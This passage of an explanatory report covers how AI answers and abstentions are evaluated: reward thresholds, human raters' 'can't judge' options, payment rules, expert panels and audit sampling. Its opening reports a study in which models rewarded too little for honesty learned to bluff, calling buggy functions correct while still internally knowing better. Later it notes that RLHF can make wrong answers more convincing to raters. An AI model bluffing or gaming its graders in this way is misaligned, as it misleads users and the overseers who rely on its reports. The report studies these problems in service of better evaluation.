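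Let b be the payment for "correct", r the payment for a valid failing input, and p the model's chance of finding one when there is a bug. Calling a buggy function correct always earns b, while looking for the bug earns pr on average. Being honest therefore pays only if

pr > b

One coding model found a valid input in 73.5% of its attempts before this training. For that model, the reward for a failing input has to be at least 1.36 times the reward for an unchecked "correct". In these experiments and similar ones on logic and mathematics, no training run above its model's threshold ended in near-constant bluffing, while most runs well below it did. Some models close to the threshold recovered because training improved their success rate before they stopped trying.

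Setting the reward for honesty at three times the break-even level caused the opposite error, with two coding models calling about half of the correct functions buggy. The developer has to base the reward on the model's success rate, much as a developer using human raters would have to base the penalty on the raters' detection rate.

Bottman and Oblomkov also examined the internal activations of a model that had learned to bluff on the logic task. A simple classifier fitted to the model's activations before that training could still recover the true answer from them afterwards. As in the simulated shop, the reward had changed what the model reported more than what it could work out.

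## Do evaluators admit when they cannot judge?

Many rating tasks don't let people say that they can't judge. When a paired comparison requires a choice, a rater who has no idea which response is better still picks one, and the developer stores that pick alongside the picks of raters who knew.

### How a forced choice records ignorance

Suppose 100 raters compare the ringworm diagnosis with "I can't tell from this information". Twenty recognise that the description also fits Lyme disease and choose the decline. The other 80 don't know which response is better. If they pick at random, the decline wins by about 60 votes to 40. That is a smaller majority than the 20 informed raters alone would have given it, but the right response still wins.

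Now suppose the 80 uninformed raters lean mildly toward firm replies, and 65% of them pick the diagnosis. The diagnosis wins by 52 votes to 48, although every rater who understood the case voted against it. In this example, it wins whenever more than 62.5% of the uninformed raters choose it. Hiring more raters doesn't help if the new ones know as little and lean the same way.

If the 80 had a "can't judge" option and used it, the decline would win by 20 votes to none. A tie button is a poor substitute because training on a tie pulls the two responses' scores together, as if the rater had found them equally good, whereas a developer can leave "can't judge" votes out of the training data.

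### Ratings without settled opinions

A rater who scores the same item differently the next time may have had no real view of it. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), which argues that RLHF may not reflect genuine preferences, proposes several tests for such inconsistency. A developer can show a rater the same item twice, reword it, change the order of presentation, or compare the rater's scores on different items that involve the same value.

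Ghafouri and colleagues applied the repetition test to PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot responses. They found 44 cases in which someone had given identical exchanges ratings at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100. The researchers concluded that the rater had no real preference in 25 of the 44 cases and had formed one on the spot in another 14. Because they selected these cases for being inconsistent, the figures don't show how common such ratings are.

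Ghafouri and colleagues ran the rewording test on PluriHarms, a dataset by Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) in which 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 requests was, from 0 to 100. Three pairs of requests meant the same thing in different words. In about 17% of the comparisons, the same rater's scores for the two versions were more than 30 points apart. One rater gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to the same request in other technical terms. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that people asked about reactors may not know enough to assess the danger. The rater in the rash case has the same problem, and the rating form doesn't show it.

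Their best-known result is that filtering out inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict, harmful or not, for 18.6% of the requests, according to the abstract. They measured inconsistency by how much each person's scores varied among requests on the same theme, compared with that person's scores in general. The half of the raters with the more variable scores also judged requests to be about 13 points less harmful on average.

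The appendix suggests a smaller effect than the published figure. In a simulation with five raters per request, using only the consistent half of raters flipped 17 of the 150 verdicts (11%), and using only the inconsistent half flipped 11 verdicts. The published figure seems to combine the two, since they add up to 28 verdicts, or 18.7%. The 11% figure is the better estimate of the effect of removing inconsistent raters. The measure of consistency is also debatable, because Li and colleagues chose requests that ranged from harmless to clearly harmful, and a person who distinguished carefully between mild and serious requests on one theme could look inconsistent.

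Judging harm is a different task from judging facts. Li and colleagues had people rate requests rather than answers and told them to go by their own values, so two raters who disagree may both be reporting their views accurately. A factual question, such as what year a railway station opened, has an answer that doesn't depend on the rater's values. Consistency is also less informative about factual judgments, because a rater who always believes firmly worded answers can pass a consistency test by making the same mistake every time.

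### What happens when people can say "don't know"

Survey researchers have long known that people give opinions they don't have. In a survey published in 1980, George Bishop and colleagues asked people around Cincinnati whether they wanted to repeal the Public Affairs Act, a law the researchers had invented, and about a third gave an opinion.

A "don't know" option lets evaluators admit that they cannot judge, but some people use it to avoid thinking. *The Impact Of "No Opinion" Response Options On Data Quality* (Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues, 2002) analysed nine experiments in three household surveys. People were more likely to choose "no opinion" if they had less education or put little effort into the survey. They also chose it more often on later questions and when they answered secretly instead of aloud. Leaving the option out didn't make answers less consistent over time, which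 suggests that it didn't force many people to invent opinions. Krosnick and colleagues concluded that offering the option may hide some real opinions.

That became the conventional wisdom, according to *Estimating public opinion from surveys* (2024), which argues for reassessing it. The interviews date from around 1990 and asked respondents for their opinions on policy. A person can usually work out what they think about a tax with some effort, but an untrained rater can't work out by introspection whether a rash is ringworm. Developers therefore have less to gain from forcing raters to choose.

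The finding about effort is more likely to apply to raters. They usually work alone at a screen, often through long batches, and Krosnick and colleagues found that survey respondents were most drawn to "no opinion" under similar conditions. Some raters who click "can't judge" on the railway station's opening year could have found the year with a two-minute search.

### Judging after reading an answer

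Raters usually read the model's answer before deciding whether they know enough to judge it, and seeing an answer can change that decision. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested this in five experiments with 3,132 participants. Everyone got six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could leave any answer blank or write "I don't know". Some also had access to advice from an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, and the researchers had chosen questions that it almost always got wrong.

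In the first four experiments, participants decided for each question whether to ask for the advice. In the last experiment, Study 4, the advice appeared automatically. Some groups received only a flat fee. Others also gained 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, while "I don't know" left their pay unchanged. This scoring matches Kalai and colleagues' rule with L = 1.

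| Study and payment | "I don't know", no AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a, flat fee | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b, flat fee | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2, flat fee | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, paid for accuracy | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, flat fee | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, paid for accuracy | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, flat fee | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
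| 4, paid for accuracy | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

When people were paid a flat fee, access to the AI nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers and cut correct answers to about a third of the level without it. People with access answered more questions but got fewer right, so the AI's advice must have led some to give up answers they would otherwise have got right. In Study 2, the only one that measured confidence, access raised average confidence from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale.

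Payment only partly reversed the declines in "I don't know" answers and accuracy. In Studies 3 and 4, which repeated the payment rule with every question, the rate of "I don't know" answers rose by about 6 points after falling by 30 or more. In Study 2, which stated the rule only once, the rate hardly changed. Accuracy regained about a third of its loss in all three studies. One reason may be that people relied on the AI less. In Study 3, they asked for advice on an average of 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3.

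The payments also measure how badly people judged their own knowledge. After gains from right answers and losses from wrong ones, participants with AI advice lost an average of about 6 cents per question, and those without it lost about 1 cent. Either group would have lost nothing by leaving every answer blank.

Like the participants in Study 4, a rater comparing two responses sees the model's answer whether or not they want it. If the ringworm diagnosis appears next to "I can't tell", it may convince the rater that the question had a clear answer, which would make declining seem unnecessary. A developer could reduce this risk by asking raters whether they know the answer before showing them any responses.

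The comparison is limited because participants were answering questions rather than looking for errors, and a rater who expects errors may be warier. Marcoccia and colleagues also note that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" responses would fall as much if the AI were usually right. In that case, relying on it would often be sensible.

### Physicians who abstained

Evaluators can be more willing to admit ignorance when the task gives them a way to do so. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) had ten physicians grade AI answers to 3,800 exam-style questions. The physicians could mark each answer correct or incorrect, or abstain. The guidelines allowed abstaining only when they lacked the medical expertise to judge with confidence.

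The typical physician's abstention rate rose steadily with question difficulty, from 2.7% on the easiest group to 13.7% on the hardest. The rate rose even though each question came with five AI answers and a reference answer, which the guidelines said to use only for orientation.

Several things might explain the contrast with Marcoccia and colleagues' participants. The physicians had a separate button with a written definition, and their training may have helped them recognise the limits of their knowledge. They were also co-authors of the study, so they had a stake in the quality of the labels. The five AI answers often disagreed, which may have made each one less persuasive.

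However, the physicians varied widely in how often they abstained. On the hardest questions, the middle half of them abstained between 7% and 41% of the time, so whether a difficult answer got a verdict depended heavily on who was grading it. The trend with difficulty is also partly circular, since the same physicians rated the difficulty. Evaluating a rater's abstentions, like evaluating a model's, requires forcing an answer. Philipp and colleagues didn't ask physicians for a verdict on the answers they had declined to grade, so nobody knows whether those verdicts would have been less reliable.

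Nine AI models graded the same answers under the same criteria. Seven abstained on about 0.5% of answers or fewer, and the two that agreed most closely with the physicians never abstained. A developer who replaced the physicians with either of those two would get similar grades but would not know which ones to check again.

### What rating guidelines tell raters to do

Published guidelines differ widely in how they handle responses that raters cannot verify. The 2025 guidelines for *HelpSteer3-Preference*, an open collection of human preference data, had raters flag certain tasks and leave them unrated. These included requests for medical, legal or financial advice, questions that depended on events after July 2024 and, for most raters, anything that required coding. The rash case would never have entered the dataset. This avoids uninformed ratings, but a model trained only on such data has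 to generalise from other subjects when a user asks about a rash.

Other projects let raters record that they couldn't decide. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), three annotators compared claims from AI responses with evidence and could choose "not enough info". That was the final label for 559 of 1,913 claims (29%), compared with 250 that the evidence refuted. If the annotators had been forced to call every claim true or false, readers couldn't have told those 559 from the claims that the evidence settled. The label means that the evidence was inadequate, which isn't quite the same as a rater lacking expertise.

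Evaluators can also look up the answer if they have time. Annotators checking answers for *UrduMMLU* (2026), a set of multiple-choice exam questions in Urdu, could use Google or Wikipedia and could also mark themselves as unsure. The target was 15 to 30 seconds per question, including the search. That may be enough time to confirm a country's capital but not to check a diagnosis.

Some guidelines don't require evaluators to check everything. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), annotators looked for errors in a medical chatbot's responses but didn't have to verify the references. Many noted incorrect ones anyway. People who use a dataset without knowing what was left unchecked may assume that anything not marked as an error was checked.

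Google reportedly told contractors to stop skipping prompts that required expertise they lacked. In December 2024, Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* described internal guidance, seen by TechCrunch, that told them to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note saying that they didn't know the field. They had previously been free to skip such prompts, including ones on coding or mathematics. One contractor objected that skipping was supposed to pass the task to someone better qualified.

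Google replied that raters also give useful feedback on style and format, and that their ratings don't directly affect its algorithms. Rating only the parts one understands is reasonable if the form has separate scores for style and accuracy. If there is only one overall score, a rater who understands only the style will score the whole response on style. The note helps only if the developer uses it, and the basic preference record described earlier has no place for one.

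The following year, according to Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, the *Guardian* reported that Google raters without special expertise were checking the accuracy of responses on subjects such as astrophysics and medicine. One rater said managers had pressed for faster work on topics including chemotherapy for bladder cancer.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend offering "unsure" or "cannot judge" as an option, tracking how often raters use it and not penalising them for doing so. But how raters are paid also affects whether they use it honestly. Raters paid only for completed items lose money by skipping, while those paid the same for a skip can earn it without reading anything.

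### Paying raters to skip

Shah and Zhou (2016), in *Double or Nothing*, devised a payment rule under which raters earn the most, on average, by skipping exactly the questions where their confidence is below a threshold T. The organisers choose T and mix in gold questions, whose answers they know, without telling raters which ones they are. A rater's pay starts at a small amount. Each correct gold answer multiplies it by 1/T, a skipped gold question leaves it unchanged, and a single wrong gold answer reduces it to zero.

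With T = 0.5, three gold questions and a maximum of 80 cents, the pay starts at 10 cents and doubles with each correct answer:

| Result on the three gold questions | Pay |
|---|---|
| All skipped | 10 cents |
| One correct, two skipped | 20 cents |
| Two correct, one skipped | 40 cents |
| All correct | 80 cents |
| Any wrong | 0 |

To see why this works, let M be the pay a rater expects from the other gold questions, and let p be the rater's confidence in an answer to this one. Skipping leaves M unchanged. Answering yields M/T with probability p and nothing otherwise, so the expected pay is

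p × M/T + (1 − p) × 0 = pM/T

This is more than M only when p > T. If M is 20 cents and T is 0.5, a rater who is 70% sure expects 28 cents from answering and should answer, while one who is 40% sure expects 16 cents and should skip. M cancels out, so the threshold doesn't depend on how well the rater expects to do on other questions. Any question might be a gold one, so the rater should apply the same threshold to all of them.

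A gentler rule that adds up points, like Kalai and colleagues' partial-credit rule for models, would produce the same threshold but pay too much for no work. On two-option questions with T = 0.5, someone who clicks at random or skips everything would collect 40 of the 80 cents on average, compared with 10 cents under the multiplying rule. Shah and Zhou prove that their multiplying rule is the only one that gives raters the right incentive and pays nothing when every gold answer they attempt is wrong.

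Skipping everything can still pay well if the threshold is high. With T = 0.9 and three gold questions, a rater who skips them all receives 0.9³ of the maximum, or 58 of the 80 cents. About 20 gold questions would be needed to reduce that to 10 cents. Developers who want raters to be very sure therefore need many more questions with known answers, or they will be paying for the low-effort "don't know" answers that Krosnick and colleagues described.

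Shah and Zhou tested the multiplying rule on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online platform for small paid tasks. Workers identified the Golden Gate Bridge, dog breeds, heads of countries, the continents that flags belonged to and textures in images. For each task, 35 workers could skip questions and were paid by the multiplying rule, while another 35 could not skip and earned a fixed amount per correct answer. Shah and Zhou then took majority votes from small groups of workers. In most cases the votes contained fewer errors under the multiplying rule, often half as many or fewer, at the same or lower cost.

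Because the button and the payment rule changed together, the experiments don't show how much each contributed. Shah and Zhou call the results preliminary and doubt that workers fully understood the rule after a few minutes. The theory assumes that raters care only about their average pay. Since one mistake costs a rater all of that pay, a cautious rater might skip questions even when their confidence is well above T.

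The rule also depends on how accurate a rater's confidence is. In Marcoccia and colleagues' Study 2, participants with AI advice reported an average confidence of about 74 out of 100 even when mistakes cost them money, but they got only 17% of the questions right. With T = 0.5, most of them would presumably have kept answering. A payment rule based on confidence does little to prevent errors if the model's response has already convinced the rater.

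The most serious limitation is that gold questions need to resemble the ones nobody can check. Organisers can use a decline as a gold question only if they already know whether it was justified, which is easier to find out for the opening year of a well-documented railway station than for a rash no doctor has examined. If the gold questions come only from subjects that are easy to check, raters who notice can answer those carefully and guess on the rest without losing pay. Even honest raters may be good at recognising when they are unsure about flags but bad at it with rashes.

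*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) offers some evidence that gold questions are useful for preference data. Ninety annotators each made nine comparisons, two of them gold, and earned a bonus for getting both gold ones right. The annotators who earned the bonus were also more accurate on the other seven. But the researchers could measure that accuracy only because they had reference labels for those seven too.

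## How far do expert panels help?

Experts catch more wrong answers than other raters do. They can also often tell whether anyone could have answered a question, even if they don't know the answer themselves, as a dermatologist can in the rash case. In Backus and Little's theory, this kind of check makes it safe for a good expert to admit ignorance.

But experts are expensive and often disagree. Developers can't have them grade every response, so they need to know how to set up a small panel and how much they can infer from its verdicts about the many responses it never sees.

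### How much more do experts know?

GPQA, a 2023 set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, gives an idea of the gap between experts and non-experts. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), highly skilled people from other fields got 34% right, although they could search the web and spent more than 30 minutes per question on average. Guessing would have got 25%. People with a PhD in the relevant field, or working toward one, got 65%, or 74% after discounting what they later recognised as mistakes or flawed questions.

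A skilled outsider could therefore do little to judge whether a model was right to decline these questions, because even half an hour of searching would rarely show whether the answer it gave when forced to was correct. The gap between experts and outsiders is probably larger here than for most questions users ask, since the question writers chose topics that are hard to look up. But even the experts' 65% accuracy is too low for one expert's verdict to serve as an answer key.

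Diamond, the best-known subset of GPQA, exaggerates the gap further because its 198 questions include only those that both expert checkers got right and most of the non-experts got wrong. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* lists the 65% and 34% figures beside Diamond, but they appear to come from the full set.

### Judging whether a question could be answered

In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model abstains when people think it should. They took multiple-choice questions from medical exams and had GPT-4.1-mini remove the most informative clue from each. Annotators then judged whether a clinician would abstain on the edited question by deferring, asking for more information or ordering tests. They said yes for 38 of 49 questions (78%). The account of this evaluation doesn't give the number of annotators or their medical qualifications,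 so a panel of specialists might have judged differently.

The researchers compared these judgments with the choices of a model from the Qwen family, which could pick "abstain" as one of its options:

| Annotators' judgment | Model abstained | Model answered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clinician would abstain | 5 | 33 | 38 |
| A clinician could answer | 2 | 9 | 11 |

The annotators considered 5 of the model's 7 abstentions appropriate, an abstention precision of 71.43%. The model abstained in 5 of the 38 cases where abstention was appropriate, a recall of 13.16%. Machcha and colleagues conclude that the model rarely abstains unnecessarily but often fails to abstain when it should.

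The precision figure doesn't show that the model could tell which questions to decline. The annotators thought it should abstain on 78% of the questions, so a model that declined seven at random would have had an expected precision of 78%. This model abstained on 13% of the questions where the annotators wanted it to and on 18% of those where they didn't. With so few cases, the true precision could be anywhere from about 36% to 92%, and the true recall from about 6% to 27%. The results do show that the model abstained much less often than the annotators thought it should.

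A panel that judges only whether a question is answerable also leaves out how likely the model is to be right. On the study's larger set of questions from MedQA, a collection based on medical licensing exams, Qwen3-8B chose the correct option about 59% of the time before the edits and 47% afterwards. The answer options probably helped, and the model may have seen some of the original questions in training. Whether 47% accuracy is high enough to justify answering depends on the penalty for a wrong answer, so the panel also needs to know that penalty to judge whether the model was right to decline.

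### How often do physicians agree?

The largest public record of doctors grading AI responses comes from HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025, with criteria physicians wrote for judging the responses. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians of whether a response met a particular criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. They marked 77% of the criteria as met, and marking at random at that rate would have led them to disagree about 35% of the time.

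For some of the conversations, a separate group of physicians had recorded what kind of uncertainty was involved:

| Kind of uncertainty in the conversation | Cases where the graders disagreed |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical ambiguity | 13.4% |
| Missing context or unclear wording | 28.0% |

Physicians disagreed no more than usual when medicine had no clear answer, but about twice as often when the user had left something out. The rash case is an example of the second, since the user could have said whether the patch itched. One doctor might want the response to ask about that, while another might accept "probably ringworm" with a warning about ticks. They could grade the response differently even if both agreed that the description fits two diseases.

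Borgohain and Mariathas suggest giving graders fuller scenarios. That should make the grades more consistent, but it would also remove many of the cases in which a model ought to abstain. The improvement might also be small, since the kind of uncertainty explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Most of the rest seems to depend on the particular response and criterion. In 94% of the cases there were only two graders, so there was no majority when they disagreed.

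Later projects have found similar levels of agreement. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, two physicians agreed on 75.6% of 911 items, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.51. *ClinConsensus* (2026) compared two groups of physicians on 82,500 decisions about Chinese medical responses and found substantial but uneven agreement. The cases with the weakest agreement often involved plausible responses that didn't spell out important details, such as when to seek emergency care.

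Doctors don't always agree with themselves, either. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked at the same breast biopsy slides twice. For atypia, a borderline category between harmless and cancerous, they gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time.

AI graders sometimes match this level of agreement. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports that Gemma-4-31B scored 0.698 against HealthBench's physicians, while the physicians scored 0.672 against each other. These scores are macro F1, which averages how well a grader identifies the criteria a response met and those it didn't, with 1 being perfect. *JHealthBench-L* reports that AI graders scored lower than physicians, about 0.67 compared with 0.73, on a smaller set of 52 overlapping cases. The scores measure agreement rather than correctness, so an AI that agrees with doctors may repeat the mistakes they share.

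### Designing a panel

These disagreements suggest how a panel should judge a decline:

1. Each expert reads the question alone and says whether anyone could answer it from the information given. They don't yet see the model's response or the other experts' views.
2. The organisers show each expert the model's forced answer. The expert marks it correct or incorrect, or says that they can't judge it.
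3. If the experts disagree, they exchange reasons and may change their verdicts. A further expert then decides, or records the case as unresolved.

The experts need to work separately at first because the most senior or confident person may otherwise influence the rest. For a similar reason, *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) collected its experts' estimates confidentially and kept them anonymous. Marcoccia and colleagues observed that seeing an AI's answer made people much less willing to say "I don't know", and hiding the forced answer also prevents this effect.

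Separate questions about answerability and correctness help the panel interpret the forced answer:

| Panel's view of the question | Forced answer is correct | Forced answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable | The decline may have been needless, so the organisers should repeat the question | Evidence that the model was right to decline |
| Not answerable | The model guessed luckily, and declining was right | Declining was right |

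### When experts get the answer key wrong

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 very hard questions, shows how much these precautions matter. Experts wrote and reviewed the questions, but The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that a July 2025 audit by the research organisation FutureHouse found about 29% of the biology and chemistry answers to be wrong or misleading. AI World attributes the problem partly to the review process, in which reviewers were told to spend no more than five minutes on each explanation.

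HLE also accepted only questions that leading models had answered incorrectly, which tends to concentrate errors in the answer key. Suppose 5 of 100 submitted questions have a wrong key, and models answer 60 of the other 95 correctly. The filter removes those 60 and keeps the other 35. It also keeps all 5 questions with a wrong key, because a correct answer doesn't match the key. The share of wrong keys rises from 5% to 12.5%. A developer who tests abstention using only questions that a model gets wrong would have the same problem.

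*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rechecked all 2,500 questions with a process much like the panel above. Outside experts judged the question and the answer separately, AI models tried each question eight times, and another group of experts weighed the evidence. If a question seemed repairable, two teams independently proposed corrections before a final review. The researchers approved 668 questions as they stood and repaired 1,143. They left the other 689 as uncertain, either because the experts still disagreed or because deciding would have required outside sources, unusual assumptions or knowledge the reviewers lacked.

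The eight models tested scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the revised set, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original wording or answer had been wrong. Many of the models' apparent errors had therefore come from faults in the test. A wrong answer key can also make a needless decline look justified, because the answer a model gives when forced may be correct but marked as an error.

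HLE-Diamond, a refined and updated set of 1,000 questions, followed later in 2026. Artificial Analysis uses it instead of the original in its main index of model performance.

### Weighting experts by their performance

A panel can give each expert an equal vote or give more weight to those who do well on gold questions. The best-known version of the second approach is Roger Cooke's "Classical Model" of structured expert judgment, from 1991. Experts estimate quantities, such as the number of people in a region who will get Lyme disease next year. For each quantity, they give a low value that they think has a 5% chance of being too high, a middle value that they think is equally likely to be too high or too low, and a high value that they think has a 5% chance of being too low.

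The experts do the same for a set of gold questions, which Cooke calls seed questions. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out how the organisers score them. Each expert's three values divide the possible answers into four ranges, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. If s_k is the share of N true values that fell in range k, and p_k is the share that should have, the organisers calculate

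T = 2N × Σ s_k ln(s_k / p_k)

The calibration score, C, is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance. The organisers read it from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. An expert's weight is C multiplied by an information score, which is higher for narrower estimates. Experts whose C is below a cut-off get no weight.

With 20 gold questions, the scores look like this:

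| True values in the four ranges | Calibration score (C) |
|---|---|
| 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1 |
| 3, 7, 7, 3 | About 0.10 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | About 0.0001 |

The last expert gave ranges much too narrow, so half of the true values fell outside them. That expert gets about one ten-thousandth of the first expert's weight before the adjustment for information.

Developers could adapt Cooke's method for judging AI responses by having experts state the probability that each answer is correct. If an expert says "80%" about 50 gold answers, about 40 should be correct. The gold questions would also need to include some that nobody can answer, to show which experts recognise them. Shah and Zhou's payment for honest skipping uses gold questions to encourage raters to admit when they are unsure, whereas Cooke's method uses them to decide whose judgment to trust.

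### Does the weighting work?

Performance weights often help, but not always. In *Attribution of global foodborne disease to specific foods*, a World Health Organization study with 112 combinations of hazard and region, performance weights gave a better overall score than equal weights in 62% of cases. Equal weights were slightly better calibrated but gave less precise estimates. Cooke and a colleague also compared the two approaches in 45 earlier studies. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that this comparison tested the weights on the same gold questions that had produced them, which favours Cooke's method.

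Most of the weight can also go to very few people. *Palliative Non-Operative Management in Geriatric Hip Fracture Patients* describes a panel of nine who answered 14 gold questions. Two surgical residents were the only well-calibrated participants, and they received 93% of the weight. The weighted panel's estimates of the chance of dying within 30 days ranged from 12% to 51% across the cases, compared with 21% to 63% under equal weights. The two residents may have been the best judges, or they may have been lucky on 14 questions.

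Using even fewer gold questions is riskier. In *A comparison of two methods for expert elicitation in health technology assessments*, weighting experts on a single gold question gave two of them more than 90% of the weight, and those two gave opposing answers to the main question. Critics cited in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) argue that ten gold questions aren't enough to show whether an expert is well calibrated. They calculate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments.

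Related questions also provide less information than the same number of independent ones. If 20 gold questions all concern tick-borne infections in the same unusually warm year, a well-calibrated expert could miss many of them for the same reason. In Calleo's simulations, related questions made the usual test reject up to 68% of well-calibrated experts instead of the intended 5%. In three real studies, Calleo estimates that sets of 18 to 21 gold questions contained as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

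A developer with 20 gold questions should probably exclude experts who do very badly on them and weight the rest equally. Finer weights would make sense only with many more gold questions from varied sources.

### Using a few experts to correct many raters

Experts can be more useful for measuring other raters' mistakes than for replacing them. Suppose ordinary raters approve 80% of a model's answers, and an expert panel finds that they accept 95% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones. If q is the share of answers that are really correct, the approval rate is

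0.80 = 0.95q + 0.60(1 − q)

Solving for q gives

q = (0.80 − 0.60) / (0.95 − 0.60) ≈ 0.57

The model's true accuracy is therefore about 57%, not 80%. The 0.35 in the denominator is the d − f gap from the earlier scoring formula, which is the 40% of wrong answers these raters catch minus the 5% of correct answers they reject. If the gap were zero, the approval rate would contain no information about accuracy.

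The result is sensitive to the experts' measurements. If the raters really accept 65% of wrong answers, the true accuracy is 50%, and if they accept 55%, it is about 63%. The experts therefore need to check enough answers, chosen to be similar to the rest.

Developers also need to measure the raters' error rates again after training, because Wen and colleagues found that RLHF can make wrong answers more convincing. Suppose training leaves this model's accuracy at 57% but makes raters accept 70% of its wrong answers instead of 60%. Approval rises from 80% to 84%, and a developer who still used the old error rates would calculate an accuracy of 69%, an apparent 12-point improvement due entirely to raters missing more errors.

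A developer can also use the measured error rates to adjust L, the penalty for wrong answers. With these raters, L would have to rise from 3 to about 6.3 to keep the threshold at 75% on average across these questions.

A more general way to combine the two groups is prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. It combines many cheap judgments, usually from an AI model but possibly from ordinary raters, with a small random sample that experts also judge:

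estimated accuracy = raters' approval rate on all answers + (share correct according to experts − raters' approval rate, both on the sample)

Suppose raters approve 80% of 5,000 answers. Experts then check a random sample of 200 from the full set and find that 55% are correct, while the raters had approved 78% of the same sample. The raters' approval rate was therefore 23 points too high on the sample, and subtracting 23 points from 80% gives an estimate that 57% of all the answers are correct.

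The correction removes the raters' average bias even if nobody knows why they make mistakes. But it adds little precision when the raters are this poor. If they wrongly approved 52 of the 200 answers and wrongly rejected 6, the margin of error is about 6.8 points, compared with 6.9 for the experts' sample alone. A refined version, which gives unreliable raters less weight, reduces the margin to about 6.2. If the raters had disagreed with the experts on only 5% of answers, the margin would be about 3.3 points. Without the raters, the experts would have had to check nearly 900 answers to get the same margin.

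Both methods correct only the overall figure. They don't show which of the 4,000 approved answers are wrong, so they are better suited to measuring a model than to training it on individual responses.

### Auditing the questions a model declined

Developers can use the same kind of sampling to check a model's abstentions. Suppose a model has declined 1,000 questions. A developer picks 50 at random, forces the model to answer them, and has experts grade the results. The developer should mix in answers that the model gave without being forced. Otherwise, the experts would know that the model had declined every question and might grade its answers more harshly.

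The experts find 15 of the 50 forced answers correct, or 30%. With a sample this size, the true share among all 1,000 declined questions is plausibly between 19% and 44%. Even 44% is far below the 75% threshold for L = 3. Answering the 50 questions would have earned 15 points and lost 105. Declining such questions is therefore a good policy at a penalty of 3, and at any penalty above about 0.8.

The 30% is an average, so it doesn't show that each decline was right. To check, the developer could ask the model each of the 50 questions another 20 times. If it answers six of them correctly nearly every time, about 12% of its declines were needless, and the developer could improve the model by teaching it to answer those questions while still declining the rest.

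Experts can't always grade every answer. If they couldn't judge ten of the 50 and found 12 of the other 40 correct, the developer shouldn't drop the ten and report 30%, because those questions may be harder than the rest. The score would be 24% if all ten were wrong and 44% if all ten were correct. Both are below 75%, so the missing verdicts don't affect the conclusion in this sample.

If two experts each spend ten minutes on every answer, the original audit takes about 17 hours of their combined time. Narrowing the range to about five points either side of 30% would take roughly 320 answers and more than 100 hours, for one model and one subject.

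Adding experts also doesn't remove errors they all share. If three experts are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time, and larger panels do better. But if they all learned the same outdated treatment guideline, and it gives the wrong answer to 10% of questions, a panel of any size can get at most 90% right. Choosing experts with different training, and asking for sources as well as opinions, makes shared errors easier to notice.

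### When no expert knows the answer

*UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) includes 500 unsolved questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. Each had been online for at least two years without a reply, despite many views and votes. The topics range from mathematics and physics to history and science fiction. Some questions may be unsolved only because the right person hasn't seen them.

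Nie and colleagues had no answer key, so they relied on the idea that checking an answer can be easier than finding one. They had AI models check each proposed answer repeatedly for factual and logical errors, and kept only the answers that passed. Models from 2025 or earlier produced passing answers to 144 questions. Human experts checked the answers to 91 of these questions and accepted 10, including six in mathematics. The rejected answers often cited references that don't exist, which the AI checkers had missed.

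On those 91 questions, a model would have scored better by declining them all if each wrong answer lost more than about 0.12 points. Attempting them was still worthwhile, because experts reviewed the answers before anyone relied on them, and a solution to a long-unsolved question can be very valuable. The same answers would do much more harm if a model gave them to users as established facts.

The AI checkers can't replace the experts for judging abstention either. Nie and colleagues tested them against the answer key on 500 answers to HLE questions. The version with the highest precision approved about 40 answers, of which 16 were correct, and rejected 49 correct ones. Its accuracy was 85%, but rejecting every answer would have scored 87%. Because it rejected about three-quarters of the correct answers, a model trained on its verdicts would score highest by declining every question if each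 rejected answer lost it more than about a third of a point.

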